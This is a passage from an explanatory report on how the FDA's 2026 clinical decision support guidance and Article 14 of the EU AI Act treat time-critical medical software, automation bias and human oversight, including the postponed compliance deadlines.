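The boundary is less clear for much of intensive care. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that use in an ICU does not by itself make software a device. They also said that predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't always make a decision time-critical, although one of their examples of a device predicts cardiovascular events over that same period. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical, so a vancomycin dose due in three hours could be argued either way.

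The January revision moved the time limit from the third condition to the fourth. The FDA now also tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software fails only the third condition. A program that gives one urgent treatment instruction is not covered, because the move means it also fails the fourth.

The FDA recommends that software seeking the exemption provide much of what a hurried clinician would want to see. The software or its labelling should identify the inputs, and the output should show which values are missing, corrupted or unexpected. The most relevant information should come first, to avoid overload. But developers may use other methods, and officials at the briefing had no specific advice on what usability testing would show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. They said that a language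 model could qualify for the exemption if it enabled such a review.

The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and cites a single paper from a 2004 aerospace conference. Most later experiments also suggest an increase, but their results are less consistent, and only one of Swaroop and colleagues' two experiments found a significant increase. The FDA's legal conclusion doesn't depend on bias increasing with urgency, because someone with 30 seconds can't review the basis for a complex recommendation, whether or not they are biased towards it.

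Rules for generative AI, which includes language models, may change. In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes in a discussion paper to judge risk by clinical significance and by how autonomously the device acts. The paper sets no requirements, and the comment period closed in October.

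### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law puts more weight on the person using the system. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment.

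Article 14 sets no minimum time for review, but it requires oversight measures to suit the risks and the context of use. A regulator could therefore argue that a system for emergencies needs a display that staff can check in seconds. A developer, however, could try to meet the duty to make staff aware of automation bias with a warning in the manual. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since Lyell and colleagues' students knew that the alerts could be wrong and still followed most of the false ones.

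The law requires a second check only when a system identifies a person remotely, for example from their face. Two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There is no equivalent rule for drug doses, even though a wrong dose can kill. Such a blanket rule would be hard to follow at night in a small unit.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems in the areas that the Act lists separately, such as biometrics, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. The regulation also softened the separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures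 to support AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, and this may include systems in many public hospitals. A private hospital that installs an existing dosing program in July 2028 could use it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as the manufacturer doesn't significantly change the design.
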